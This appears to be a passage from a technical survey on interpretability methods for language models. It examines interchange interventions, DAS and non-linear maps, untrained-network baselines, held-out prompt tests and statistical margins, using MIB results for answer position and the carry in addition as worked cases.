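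But the maps couldn't fit every algorithm in practice. One causal model for the task with two pairs copies the first object into a variable and compares it later, and its IIA stayed near 50% for every kind of map. The activations did contain the information, since 1,280,000 random inputs all produced different activations. With only 1,000 training pairs, the map could memorize them and reach an IIA above 99% on the training data. With 1,280,000 pairs, it couldn't learn the general rule, and its IIA stayed below 55% even on the training data.

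The distances between activations suggest why. In the third layer, the closest two inputs with different answers were about 270 times as far apart as the closest two with the same answer. For the inputs themselves, the ratio was only 2. Training had squeezed together the activations for inputs that the network didn't need to distinguish, which makes the identity of a single object hard to extract from them.

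### Networks built to use a known algorithm

The problem isn't confined to untrained networks. Sutter and colleagues also trained networks to use one algorithm and then tested whether the maps could tell it from another. Let A, B and C be three equality tests. The task has two equivalent forms:

$$(A \wedge B) \vee (B \wedge C) \;=\; B \wedge (A \vee C)$$

One algorithm computes "A and B" and "B and C", then joins the results with "or". The other computes "A or C", then joins the result to B with "and". They always give the same answer, but their intermediate variables differ, so swaps can tell them apart.

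One network was trained to hold the first algorithm's variables in chosen neurons of its second layer, and another was trained to do the same with the second algorithm's variables. With a linear map, the correct algorithm had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 100% in each network. The wrong one scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With the non-linear map, both algorithms scored close to 100% in both networks.

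This is the clearest evidence against unrestricted maps, because the right answer is known and the method can't find it. It is weaker evidence for linear maps, because the training put each variable in its own group of neurons, an arrangement that a linear map can find. A network that learns the task without this constraint may arrange them differently.

### Turning the comparison into a test

A single random network is a weak basis for comparison, because another random draw of the weights could score higher or lower. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a formal hypothesis test that uses many random networks.

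1. Run the whole method on the trained network and record its score T. The method includes the search over layers and subspaces, so T might be the best IIA in any layer.
2. Create B networks with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Run the whole method again on each of them, with the same search, and record the scores T₁ to T_B.
4. Count how many of these are at least as high as T, and compute

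$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\,b : T_b \ge T\,\}}{B+1}$$

With 19 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, which occurs when the trained network scores higher than all of them. If two of the 19 match or exceed its score, the p-value is 3/20, or 0.15. A p-value strictly below 0.05 requires at least 20 random networks.

Because step 3 repeats the search, the test compares the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network. If she instead tested each of 32 layers separately and divided the threshold of 0.05 by 32, she would need at least 639 random networks to reach significance in any layer.

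According to the paper, applying the test to probes removes some false discoveries and greatly reduces the effects that remain. But the p-value doesn't measure how much training contributed. Suppose a task has two answers, the trained network has an IIA of 90%, and 19 random networks score from 80% to 85%. Then p is 0.05, although the best random network is 35 points above chance and the trained network is only 40 points above it. Papers should report the random networks' scores alongside the p-value.

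The paper itself calls correcting for such artifacts a low bar. Training changes a network in many ways, and some of them may make the search easier without creating the variable in question. Scoring higher than the random networks therefore shows that training affected the score, but not that the carry explains the difference. Two incompatible causal models might both pass this test.

The test is also useless when the map is flexible enough for random networks to score 100%. No trained network can score higher, so p is 1 however good the trained network's representation is.

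A failed search on the untrained network can make a localization claim look better supported than it is. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on the smallest Pythia model with random weights, the loss hardly moved between 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then dropped suddenly. Had they stopped at 5,000 steps, they would have concluded that the method found nothing in an untrained network. For the two smallest models, the search succeeded only with higher numerical precision and a larger learning rate. The untrained network should therefore get at least as much training time and tuning as the trained one.

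Researchers can also randomize only one block of the network, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests, to test whether the result depends on what that block learned. Makelov and colleagues ran this type of test when they inserted an MLP with random weights into GPT-2's computation. Researchers can instead use a checkpoint from early in training, when the network has learned something about language but can't yet do the task. For the Pythia model, that would be before step 3,000.

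The compute required varies widely. Randomizing one block may take only an extra run of the network, but repeating a DAS search on 19 networks takes 19 searches, which is a lot of compute for a large model.

### What success in an untrained network means

One objection is that random networks are an unfair comparison because they preserve the input so well. The Pythia results support this objection, since they suggest that an untrained network can be an easier target for a flexible map than a trained one. In the smallest two models, the non-linear maps reached 100% at random initialization but did worse after full training. Sutter and colleagues suspect that late in training, the activations of these small models bunch together in a few directions, which makes the information harder to reach. In the larger model, a map with four layers did worse at step 1,000 of training than at step 0, perhaps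 because the model was mostly ignoring context at that stage.

This reply is correct, but it doesn't support the original claim. If the map can compute the variable from a scrambled copy of the input, that may also explain why it succeeds in the trained network. The reply does show that a tie isn't evidence against the variable. A trained network could represent the order of the names and still tie with a random one, because the map would succeed either way. The researcher's method can't answer the question, so she needs a less flexible map or a better experiment.

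Another reply is that the theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new ones. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. In their main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When they used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a map that worked for the random network. In the trained network, the non-linear map still reached 100% and the linear map scored reasonably high.

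That result is encouraging because new prompts separated two networks that had looked identical, but relying on it alone would be risky. In the other experiments, the maps generalized to unseen test data from the same source, even in random networks, and Sutter and colleagues say they don't know why. Memorizing particular objects can't explain this in the equality tasks, which use random vectors as objects. With more names in the training data, a flexible map might also learn a rule that works for new names.

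### How flexible may the map be?

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps, as DAS does. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when researchers have reason to believe the network encodes the variable linearly. But the method then assumes linear encoding, so the experiment can't confirm it.

Allowing only rotations can lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that a site doesn't hold a variable separately. Suppose a site stores two numbers, each 1 or −1. The first is some other variable, and the later layers add a carry whenever the two numbers are equal. The base is (1, 1), which has a carry, and the source is (−1, 1), which doesn't. Removing the carry and nothing else requires the state (1, −1). Swapping along a single direction can't produce that state, whatever the rotation, and swapping both numbers also changes the other variable. A map that re-expresses the pair as the first number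 and the product of the two makes the change possible. The product is 1 when there is a carry and −1 when there isn't, so swapping it removes the carry and leaves the first number unchanged.

Some evidence suggests that real networks use non-linear codes. Sutter and colleagues cite work that found non-linear representations in recurrent networks, days of the week arranged in a circle, and numbers arranged along a helix. A linear map can still handle the circle and the helix by selecting the subspace that contains the shape, such as the circle's plane, and swapping everything in it. Difficulties arise only when two variables share the same subspace, as in the example.

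Linear maps can also be flexible. The effect of a swap depends on which k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional activation it replaces, and choosing that subspace involves k(d − k) free parameters. In a vector with 768 entries, that is 1,532 parameters for a two-dimensional subspace and 147,456 for one that spans half of the vector. Sutter and colleagues swapped half of the dimensions in the Pythia models and found that even the linear map sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy. They take this as a sign that the map may have learned part of the task. A linear search therefore needs an untrained baseline too, especially when the subspace is large.

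A researcher could report IIA for maps of several levels of flexibility, in both the trained and the untrained network. In the larger Pythia model, maps with one or two layers reached 100% later in training, while the random network needed a deeper map. Even when the best scores are equal, the simplest map that succeeds indicates roughly how much computation the map has to add to the network's own.

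Nobody has a principled rule for how complex the method used to find a variable may be. Researchers who use probes debated the same question years earlier. Some corrected for how much a probe could memorize, others plotted accuracy against the probe's complexity, and others measured how many bits it takes to describe the probe and its errors. Sutter and colleagues say researchers never resolved this debate, and recommend deciding case by case.

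Part of the disagreement is about what "localized" means. The subtraction algorithm is an abstraction of the network that adds under the formal definition of causal abstraction, which permits any invertible map. Someone could accept that and conclude only that the definition is very permissive. Most people who say that a network computes a carry want to exclude the subtraction algorithm, so they have to restrict the map, the prompts or both.

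### The non-linear methods in the 2025 shared task

These issues matter for the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, part of which was to locate the variables in *MIB*. Only one team entered that part, and it submitted two extensions of DAS. One adds a small MLP and a tanh function, which maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. The other, called "orthogonal", adds only the tanh function. Arad and colleagues report the following IIAs for Llama-3.1, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

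| Variable | DAS | Tanh only | MLP and tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city's continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| A city's country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| A city's language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Carry in addition | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | not submitted |
| Position of the correct option | 77 (91) | not submitted | 81 (94) |
| Letter of the correct option | 94 (100) | not submitted | 95 (100) |

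The gains for cities are large and unlikely to be noise, since the test set has 1,000 examples. The gains for multiple-choice questions are smaller, and the hidden test set has only 50 questions.

Arad and colleagues cite Sutter and colleagues' work and call for more controls, but they don't report any run on an untrained network. It is therefore unclear whether the new methods found the variables more accurately or scored higher because of their extra flexibility.

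Two details suggest that the theorem's worst case didn't occur. First, the version with the MLP scored no higher than the simpler one on cities, and the simpler one didn't improve the score for the carry. A map that could make any variable appear to be present should have been able to do so for the carry. Second, according to Arad and colleagues, the MLP is active only during training. In the theorem, the inverse map carries out the algorithm during the swap, and an MLP that is absent by then can't do that. The MLP could still have influenced which subspace the search selected.

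An untrained control would be harder to run here than for the order of two names. A Llama model with random weights would answer almost no prompts correctly, so *MIB*'s filter for correct answers would leave hardly any pairs. The experimenter would have to drop that filter, and would then have no correct answers about a city's language that swapping its country ought to preserve. A linear map would probably score close to zero, so beating it would prove little. A more informative control would be an early checkpoint that already completes such sentences but often gets the facts wrong. The experimenter could then test whether the new methods gain as much over DAS there as in the finished model.

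## Testing on prompts not used to find the site

Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible maps on new sentences in trained and random networks. The two kinds of network gave similar results when the names in the sentences had appeared in the search prompts, and different results only when the names were new too. The search had used none of the test prompts in either case, so "tested on held-out data" means little unless we know what the test prompts share with the search prompts.

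### Four levels of new prompt

For the carry, a researcher could choose test prompts at any of these levels.

| What is new | Example | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| The pairs | 17+25 paired with 30+47, which the search saw only in other pairs | The search fitted particular pairs, or the best layer was lucky |
| The names or values | Sums with ones digits 7 and 5, which the search never saw | The site works only for the digits used in the search |
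| The wording | "What is the sum of 17 and 25?" after a search on "17+25=" | The site depends on the template |
| The task format | "17+25=42. True or false?" | The site controls the digits of the answer and not the carry |

New pairs are the weakest test because they can consist entirely of old prompts. A hundred prompts make 9,900 ordered pairs, and a random split of these pairs puts nearly every prompt in both halves. Dividing the prompts before pairing them avoids this. Even the weakest test can expose a lucky choice of layer, though. If swaps in each of 32 layers have a true success rate of 50%, the best layer on a set of 50 pairs will score about 65% on average. The same layer should score about 50% on new pairs.

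A split by names is stricter, especially if no name appears in both sets. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) divides 60,000 Mary and John prompts by name pair, with 42,584 for training and 17,416 for validation. Sentences about Mary and John all go in the same set, whichever name comes first, but Mary may still appear with Tom in the other set. *MIB* goes further, with a private test set for this task whose names and objects appear nowhere in the public training or test data. The equivalent for addition is to hold out combinations of ones digits. There are 100 of these, 45 of which produce a carry. Otherwise, a search might use 17+25 and the test might use 37+45, which is a different sum with the same ones digits and the same carry.

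For arithmetic, *MIB* presents each pair of numbers in six templates. Using several templates makes the search less likely to rely on one of them, but the researcher has to keep at least one out of the search to test the site on unfamiliar wording. She must also define the site by its role, such as "the last token of the second number", because the fifth token may be a digit in one template and a question mark in another.

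A subspace could pass all the other levels by making the model output 32 instead of 42, but that isn't enough to pass the true-or-false format. If the subspace really holds the carry, removing the carry should also make the model label "17+25=42" false and "17+25=32" true. There is no reason to expect this from a subspace that only raises the score of the token "32".

Passing a test lower in the table doesn't guarantee passing the ones above it. In the *RAVEL* benchmark, for example, multi-task DAS did better on new wordings than on new entities.

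### Components that transfer, and components that don't

In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a localization holds up when the prompts are reworded. They studied circuits rather than single variables, so their results bear on this question only indirectly. They collected math problems of one type that a model usually gets wrong, and searched for a small set of rows in the multi-layer perceptrons' weight matrices whose removal corrects the errors. Removing less than 1% of the rows raised accuracy from 0–36% to 76–95%, depending on the problem type.

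They then had another language model reword all 100 problems of each type, keeping the numbers, names and solution. Removing the rows found with the original wording still helped in all ten cases, by an average of 15 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 46 in Llama-3.1-8B. For four problem types, they also repeated the whole search on the reworded problems.

| Problem type | Reworded, nothing removed | Original rows removed | Newly found rows removed |
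|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading premise (Qwen) | 28% | 42% | 95% |
| Tracking a changing quantity (Qwen) | 17% | 25% | 95% |
| Gap to a target (Llama) | 25% | 60% | 94% |
| Percentage risk (Llama) | 26% | 92% | 96% |

Searching again from scratch added 53 and 70 points in the two Qwen cases, but only 4 points for percentage risk, where the original rows transferred almost completely. Liu and colleagues conclude that the circuits capture components linked with the recurring error and not just the wording of a template. This is convincing for percentage risk, but for tracking a changing quantity, removing the rows gained 90 points on the original wording and only 8 on the new one, so most of what the search found was tied to the wording or the particular prompts.

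Part of the difference between the last two columns may come from overfitting. Each score covers all 100 problems, including the 80 or so that the search used, so the newly found rows have an advantage on most of the test. Scores on the remaining 20 or so would make a fairer comparison.

Transfer has gone better for single neurons tied to a particular person or place. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, 2026) searched Qwen2.5-7B for neurons that respond consistently to one entity across phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They then tested these neurons on a different format, ordinary factual questions. For 131 of 200 entities, reversing the sign of the neuron's activation stopped the model from recalling facts about that entity but left its recall of facts about other entities mostly intact.

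For these 131, they also replaced the name in the question with "X" and activated the neuron there. On the 109 questions that the model could normally answer, one of its five most likely next tokens began a correct answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated a neuron for the wrong entity. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which they acknowledge may make the result look better than it is. The effects were weaker in the six other models.

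Yona and colleagues also repeated the search with altered names. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron as the correct spelling, and many acronyms and translations of other names led to the same neuron as the original name. Repeating the search complements a transfer test. If the old site fails on new wording, a new search can show whether the variable is at a different site for that wording or whether the first search found something else.

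### The same heads, but not the same algorithm

Changing the prompt can also show that the components are correctly identified but their function is wrongly described. Wang and colleagues described the GPT-2 small circuit for the Mary and John task as a three-step algorithm that finds the names, discards any that appear twice, and outputs the one that remains. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, added the words "Mary was happy" between the trip to the store and John's gift of a drink, so that both names appear twice. The algorithm would discard both names, but GPT-2 still favors "Mary" over "John" with a probability of about 89%. Wang and colleagues had tested the model on similar sentences but left the circuit's behavior on them to future work.

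The circuit did better than the model on the new prompts. Its logit difference was 1.29 times the model's, and 2.59 times when "Mary" appeared three times, compared with 0.90 times on the original prompts.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test a circuit alone, which is to replace every connection outside it with an average. In the original circuit, only the second "John" has a connection to the heads that detect repeated names, so the test removed the information that "Mary" was also repeated. In the full model, one of the heads that suppress repeated names attended about equally to both names. The circuit answered correctly because the test had removed this conflicting information, and testing more sentences in the original form would not have revealed this.

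A search for circuits on the altered prompts found all 26 original heads, plus 10 extra connections when "Mary" appeared twice and another 10 when it appeared three times. The overlap in connections with the original circuit was 92% with two Marys and 85% with three. So the location generalized well, but "discard any name that appears twice" did not correctly describe what the network does in general.

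### Using a variable to predict mistakes

Rewording a prompt can also make the network fail at the task itself. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that rephrasing the Mary and John sentences reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 98% to 71%. If the network can't do a reworded sum, a failed swap is little evidence of where it normally stores the carry. A researcher should report how many new prompts the network answers correctly, and the IIA on those prompts.

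Prompts that the network gets wrong are still useful. If the network needs a variable to solve a task, it should tend to make mistakes when it computes that variable badly. To test this, Huang, Tao and colleagues located variables on ordinary prompts. For each new prompt, they then copied its value at the site into several ordinary prompts and measured how reliably this produced the expected output. If it often didn't, they predicted that the model's answer to the new prompt was wrong.

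The score for these predictions is the probability that a correctly answered prompt ranks above a wrongly answered one, so 0.5 is chance. When the language of the names in the Mary and John task changed, the method scored 0.997, compared with 0.77 for the model's confidence. The method scored highest in eight of ten altered settings, which included typos, a new currency symbol and rephrased questions.

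This is good evidence that the variables still matter on unfamiliar prompts, but it isn't the same as a high IIA on those prompts, because the ordinary prompts served as the bases. The two measures can also give different results, since some sites in early layers had a high IIA but predicted mistakes poorly. Huang, Tao and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early variables easily whether or not it answers correctly.

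### Groups of prompts that an average hides

A single score can also combine prompts on which the claim holds with others on which it fails. In the altered Mary and John task, both the model and the circuit did better when the correct name came first, and the overall logit difference was roughly the average of those for the two name orders. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) studied the original task and found subtle differences between the mechanisms for the two orders. Earlier work had pooled prompts of both orders.

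In these cases someone had to guess which groups to compare. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the swaps themselves to find the groups.

1. Keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, and choose a site by any method.
2. For every two inputs, swap the site's value in both directions. Draw a line between the inputs if both swaps give the output that the causal model predicts.
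3. Search for large groups in which at least 98% of the possible lines exist. (Finding the largest group with all of them is computationally hard, so the search is approximate.)
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, and check whether the swaps work within the predicted groups.

The simplest example is a small GPT-2 model trained to compute "(A and B) or C", where each of the three is true half the time. DAS found a site for the final answer with an IIA of about 0.78. The graph showed two groups, one where "A and B" is false and one where it is true.

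A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the site really holds only C. When "A and B" is false for both inputs, the answer is C, so the swap works. When "A and B" is true for both, the answer is always "true", and the swap works again. When it is true for only one of them, the swap gives the predicted answer half of the time. "A and B" is true for a quarter of inputs, so 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 37.5% of pairs are mixed, and

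$$\mathrm{IIA} = 0.625 \times 1 + 0.375 \times 0.5 \approx 0.81$$

which is close to the observed 0.78. An average of 0.78 could suggest a noisy representation of the answer. The groups suggest a fairly clean representation of something else.

The method also worked on a less artificial task. Gemma-2-2B is given a list of ten people who each fill a container with a liquid, and has to output the name of the person who filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the model first finds the cup's position in the list and then retrieves the person at that position. Swaps worked in both directions for only 24% of input pairs, but they worked well when the question concerned one of the first three people or the last, and poorly for the six in between.

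A classifier that used only this position selected new inputs with an IIA of 90%, and one that used features of the model's activations reached 98%. These groups are far too large to have arisen by chance in the search, since the largest fully connected group in a random graph of 512 inputs with the same density would have only seven or eight members.

However, a high score within a group can be uninformative. Li and colleagues applied the method to a subspace for a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B. The IIA on held-out pairs was only 14.3%, but they found an English-speaking group and a Spanish-speaking group, each with an IIA of about 98%. When both cities are English-speaking, the swap shouldn't change the answer, so an intervention that does nothing would also succeed. Li and colleagues rightly conclude that this subspace doesn't represent language in general. The group where "A and B"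 is true has the same problem, because every answer in it is "true". Before accepting a group as a region where the claim holds, a researcher should check the pairs within it on which the variable differs.

### How far chance can move the score

Small test sets leave a lot of room for chance. If a swap succeeds on a share p of n independent pairs, the usual 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

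For 90% accuracy on 50 pairs, the formula gives 0.90 ± 0.083, or roughly 82% to 98%. With 1,000 pairs, the margin shrinks to about 2 points. The formula is unreliable near 100%. A perfect score on 50 pairs gives a margin of zero, although a true failure rate of 6% would produce a perfect score about one time in 20.

Pairs that share prompts aren't independent, which makes the interval too narrow. If each source appears in m pairs and results from the same source have a correlation of ρ, then n pairs are worth only about

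$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Fifty pairs built from 10 sources, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 17, and the margin for 90% accuracy grows from 8 points to 14. The same applies to wording. A thousand sums in one new template give a precise score for that template, but they are a sample of one for the claim that the site works in other templates. The ten gains from rewording in *RESCUE* ranged from 8 to 66 points, so adding more problems of one type would not have revealed what happens with the others.

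The net change after an intervention isn't enough to judge whether the result is due to chance, because that also depends on how many answers improved and how many got worse. The 8-point gain in the table, from 17% to 25% of 100 problems, would be hard to attribute to chance if eight answers improved and none got worse, but it could easily be chance if 20 improved and 12 got worse.

None of these intervals accounts for variation between searches for the site. DAS starts from a random rotation, so a different start may lead to a different subspace. Suppose five searches produce subspaces that score 93%, 90%, 88%, 84% and 71% on the same 1,000 pairs. Reporting only the first, as 93% with a margin of 1.6 points, is accurate for that subspace if the researcher chose it using other data, but it misleads readers about how reliably DAS finds a subspace that scores that well.

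Liu and colleagues used a single random seed for their main results. For their controls, they started the search from ten random sets of rows. No control averaged above 13.5% accuracy, but one run reached 30%, so the starting point alone can change the result by at least 16 points.

Repeated searches can also show whether they agree on a location. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span two k-dimensional subspaces, their overlap is

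$$\frac{\lVert Q_1^{\top}Q_2\rVert_F^2}{k}$$

where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and averages k/D for random ones, or 0.0005 for two dimensions out of 4,096. Two searches that both score 90% but have almost no overlap haven't confirmed each other's location. The network may hold two copies of the variable, or one of the searches may have found a dormant pathway.

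### Does a failure refute the claim or narrow it?

Suppose a subspace passes every test on "17+25=" but fails on "What is the sum of 17 and 25?", although the network answers both correctly. One response is to restrict the claim to the first template. A claim about a stated population of prompts doesn't cover other prompts, and whether it also holds for them is a separate question. Liu and colleagues take a similar position when they say that transferring a circuit tests something different from finding it again.

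The opposing view is that a carry is a property of a sum, however the sum is written. A site that works for only one string format may hold information about that format instead of the carry, and adding "in this template" to the claim doesn't change what the site holds. Nainani and colleagues make the weaker argument that we learn little about the full model from an explanation limited to a narrow set of prompts.

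When a site identified as holding the carry fails the test on a longer question, further experiments can settle part of what the failure means. The network may compute the carry at a different token in the longer question. A new search should then find it there, and the original claim was correct but limited to the original template. The network may instead solve the longer question without a carry, in which case the causal model covers a narrower range of questions. The original claim is refuted only if the site never held the carry, even in the original template.

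In the model that computes "(A and B) or C", one could keep the claim that the site holds the final answer by limiting it to cases where "A and B" is false. Every swap in that group would fit this narrower claim, but "the site holds C" explains both those successes and the failures elsewhere. When another variable explains both, the original label was wrong. Li and colleagues offer no such replacement for the position hypothesis in the list of ten people, so it is reasonable to say that the hypothesis holds near the ends of the list and fails in the middle.

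After seeing the failures, a researcher can narrow almost any claim to some set of prompts for which it holds. The researcher should therefore use the narrowed claim to predict which *new* prompts will work, as the classifiers do, and then test that prediction.

How much a claim can be narrowed also depends on its purpose. A single template is enough for explaining how a model completes "17+25=". But a monitor has to detect a variable in whatever users type, so if the result doesn't hold under ordinary rewording, the claim fails for that purpose, even if the original experiment was sound.

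## Two claims judged from start to finish

*MIB* used the same methods to search for two variables, the position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions and the carry in two-digit addition. The search appears to have succeeded for the position and failed for the carry. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer's IIA in parentheses.

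| Variable and model | DAS | Whole-state patching | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, Gemma-2 | 79 (96) | 43 (69) | 33 (33) |
| Carry, Gemma-2 | 31 (37) | 30 (36) | 26 (26) |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 52 (66) | 35 (46) | 26 (26) |

In *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), Muratore and Mathis obtained the random-subspace scores by swapping random subspaces with as many dimensions as DAS used (16 for both variables). Versions of the benchmark differ slightly. In the latest, DAS scores 77 (93) for the position, 31 (35) for the carry in Gemma-2 and 54 (65) for the carry in Llama-3.1.

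### What the scores mean

The benchmark takes the best score among a few token positions at each layer and averages those scores over all layers, so the 79% average doesn't describe any single site. In early layers, swapping the position works best at the letter of the correct option, and in later layers it works best at the last token, so one of the two tokens scores well at most depths. The best layer's score fits a localization claim better, because such a claim is about one site. But it is the highest of many scores, so it tends to be a little too high.

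Chance is below 50% for both variables. For the position, a swap with no effect scores 33%, because it is right on only one of the three kinds of pair. For the carry, half of the pairs are random and the other half always have different carries, so a swap with no effect succeeds only on random pairs with the same carry. Of the 100 combinations of ones digits, 45 produce a carry, so two random sums have the same carry 0.45² + 0.55² = 50.5% of the time. Since only half of the pairs are random, chance is about 25%, close to the 26% that Muratore and Mathis measured.

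A random subspace thus does no better than leaving the network alone. This is expected because a random 16 of Gemma-2's 2,304 dimensions contain on average only 0.7% of the squared difference between two activations. Beating this baseline shows little more than that a swap has some effect.

### The position of the answer

Muratore and Mathis also trained DAS three times at a single site in Gemma-2, the last token at layer 17, and scored each kind of pair separately.

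| What differs between the prompts | Correct output after the swap | DAS | Swap with no effect | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Letter at the source's position | 100.0% | 0% | 50 |
| Letters | Base's usual answer | 89.5% | 100% | 35 |
| Both | Base's letter at the source's position | 85.6% | 0% | 37 |

The last row matters most because only its pairs distinguish the position from both alternatives. With 37 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 97%, which is wide but far from zero. On a slightly larger set of such pairs, the model chose the base's letter at the source's position 77% of the time and the source's own letter 5% of the time.

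Other work supports the location. *PLOT* searched the last token's activations at every layer of Gemma-2 with five random seeds, and DAS averaged 92.2% on its pairs. *PLOT* lists the selected sites for one seed. In that seed, DAS selected layer 17, as did two methods that select neurons or principal components without learning a rotation. The three DAS runs at layer 17 averaged 91.7%, so 92% is probably a fairer figure than the original 96%. DAS also did well in the benchmark's other two models, scoring 78 (93) in Llama-3.1 and 76 (96) in Qwen-2.5.

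The benchmark's pairs can't rule out that the site holds the option's distance in tokens from the start of the prompt. An experiment with grade-school science questions helps, because Muratore and Mathis swapped activations between different questions, whose lengths vary. They trained new subspaces at the same layer and token, and one trained on the correct answers made the model give the source's answer on 92.4% of 589 pairs, which a record of token distance could hardly have done.

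In these questions, however, the options always run from A to D, so each option's position matches its letter. The color questions rule out the letter and the science questions rule out the token distance, but each experiment trained its own subspaces, so no single subspace has passed both tests.

The science questions also show that "the position of the correct option" is a slightly inaccurate name. On 111 of the pairs, Gemma-2 had answered the source question incorrectly. After the swap, it followed its own wrong choice 72% of the time with the subspace trained on correct answers, and 86% of the time with one trained by the method Muratore and Mathis propose. Their method resembles DAS, but its training targets are the model's own probabilities for the listed options instead of a causal model's output. The subspace therefore seems to hold the position of the option the model is about to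 choose, whether or not that option is correct.

New labels gave mixed results. Muratore and Mathis kept the trained subspaces fixed and relabeled the options. With lowercase letters in both prompts, every trained subspace scored 100%, but a to d always appear in the same order, so a site that held the letter would also have scored 100%. Using the digits 1 to 4 in the source and capital letters in the base gave 92% to 96%, which is more convincing. With digits in the base, the score fell to between 45% and 49%, compared with about 32% without any intervention, even though Gemma-2 answers 95% of digit-labeled questions correctly. Muratore and Mathis conclude that the model doesn't rely on this subspace alone when the options have digits.

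The remaining requirements concern what the network does without a trained swap. Muratore and Mathis used whole-state patching to copy the entire activation from a prompt with lowercase labels into one with uppercase labels, and the answer moved to the source's position on all 150 pairs. The ordinary activation at this site therefore has the effect, so a dormant pathway is less likely to explain the DAS result.

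Necessity is harder to judge. A swap replaces the old position in the subspace with a new one, and it may succeed even if the model keeps a copy of the old position elsewhere, because the new one may outweigh that copy. Replacing the subspace's activation with its average would show whether the model can still find the right option without the position information in that subspace.

In the next table, "not tested" means that *MIB*, Arad and colleagues, and Muratore and Mathis report no such test. Other papers may report one.

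| Requirement (position, Gemma-2, layer 17, last token) | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps produce the predicted answer | Passed | 100% when only the position differs |
| The site holds the position and not the letter | Passed | 86% when both differ |
| The answer stays the same when the position does | Passed | 90%, from 35 pairs |
| The network needs the site | Not tested | No ablation |
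| The effect also occurs with ordinary activations | Passed | Whole-state patching |
| The result beats a random subspace | Passed | 92% against 33% |
| The result beats a geometry-matched or shuffled-label null | Not tested | |
| The result beats an untrained network | Not tested | |
| The result holds on new questions in the same format | Passed | Separate test questions |
| The result holds for reworded questions | Not tested | |
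| The result holds for other kinds of label | Failed | 45–49% with digits in the base |
| No other site holds the variable | Failed | Earlier layers hold it at the correct option's letter |

The missing untrained baseline matters because choosing 16 dimensions out of 2,304 involves 36,608 free parameters, and the benchmark trained on only about 300 pairs. The carry results are partly reassuring, because the same method, with the same number of dimensions and about 30,000 training pairs, couldn't produce a high score for the carry. It therefore can't produce one for just any variable.

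This evidence shows at most that when Gemma-2 answers four-option questions with letter labels, a 16-dimensional subspace at the last token of layer 17 holds the position of the option it is about to choose, and that changing the position stored there usually changes the answer to match. It does not show that the model needs this subspace or that it computes the position there.

### The carried digit

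*MIB* describes the Gemma-2 results as at chance and the Llama-3.1 results as "only faint signs of success". In Gemma-2, DAS beats whole-state patching by one point on both measures, so training a subspace for the carry helped very little. In Llama-3.1, DAS gains 17 points on average and 20 at the best layer, but a third of the pairs still fail at that layer.

"At chance" is slightly too strong if chance means 26%. A method that selects individual neurons reached 45% at Gemma-2's best layer, and with test sets of at least 1,000 pairs, that difference isn't noise. But 26% is the wrong baseline, because a site that holds only the finished answer would also get credit on constructed pairs such as 17+75 and 11+71. If this is true of all the constructed pairs, the possible sites should score as follows.

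| Kind of pair | Share of pairs | No influence | Holds the finished answer | Holds the carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed, different carries | 50% | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Random, different carries | about 25% | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Random, same carry | about 25% | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Total | | 25% | 50% | 100% |

Whole-state patching in Llama-3.1 reaches 46% at its best layer, close to what copying the finished answer would give. Nothing in Gemma-2 scores above 50%, so no result there needs a carry to explain it. The 66% in Llama-3.1 exceeds 50%, so the subspace must do more than copy finished answers. However, a swap could score 75% without succeeding on any of the random pairs with different carries, the only pairs where success clearly requires a carry, so the total alone doesn't establish whether DAS succeeded on them.

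Newer methods haven't changed the conclusion. Muratore and Mathis report 38 (46) for Gemma-2 and 52 (64) for Llama-3.1. These are single-seed results, although three runs at one layer of Gemma-2 all scored close to 46%. Arad and colleagues received only one carry submission, and it did no better than DAS. According to Muratore and Mathis, the official leaderboard has no arithmetic entry.

Muratore and Mathis read their Gemma-2 result more favorably. At layer 19, the model outputs the predicted sum after 46.3% of swaps. When they compare only the probabilities of the sum with a carry and the sum without one, the model prefers the right one 71.3% of the time. They conclude that the carry does move, but that the model often then writes some other number. This is possible, because Gemma-2 writes its answers digit by digit. But if they used the benchmark's mix of pairs, a site that held the finished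 answer would be right on the constructed half and could guess correctly on half of the rest, so it would score about 75% overall.

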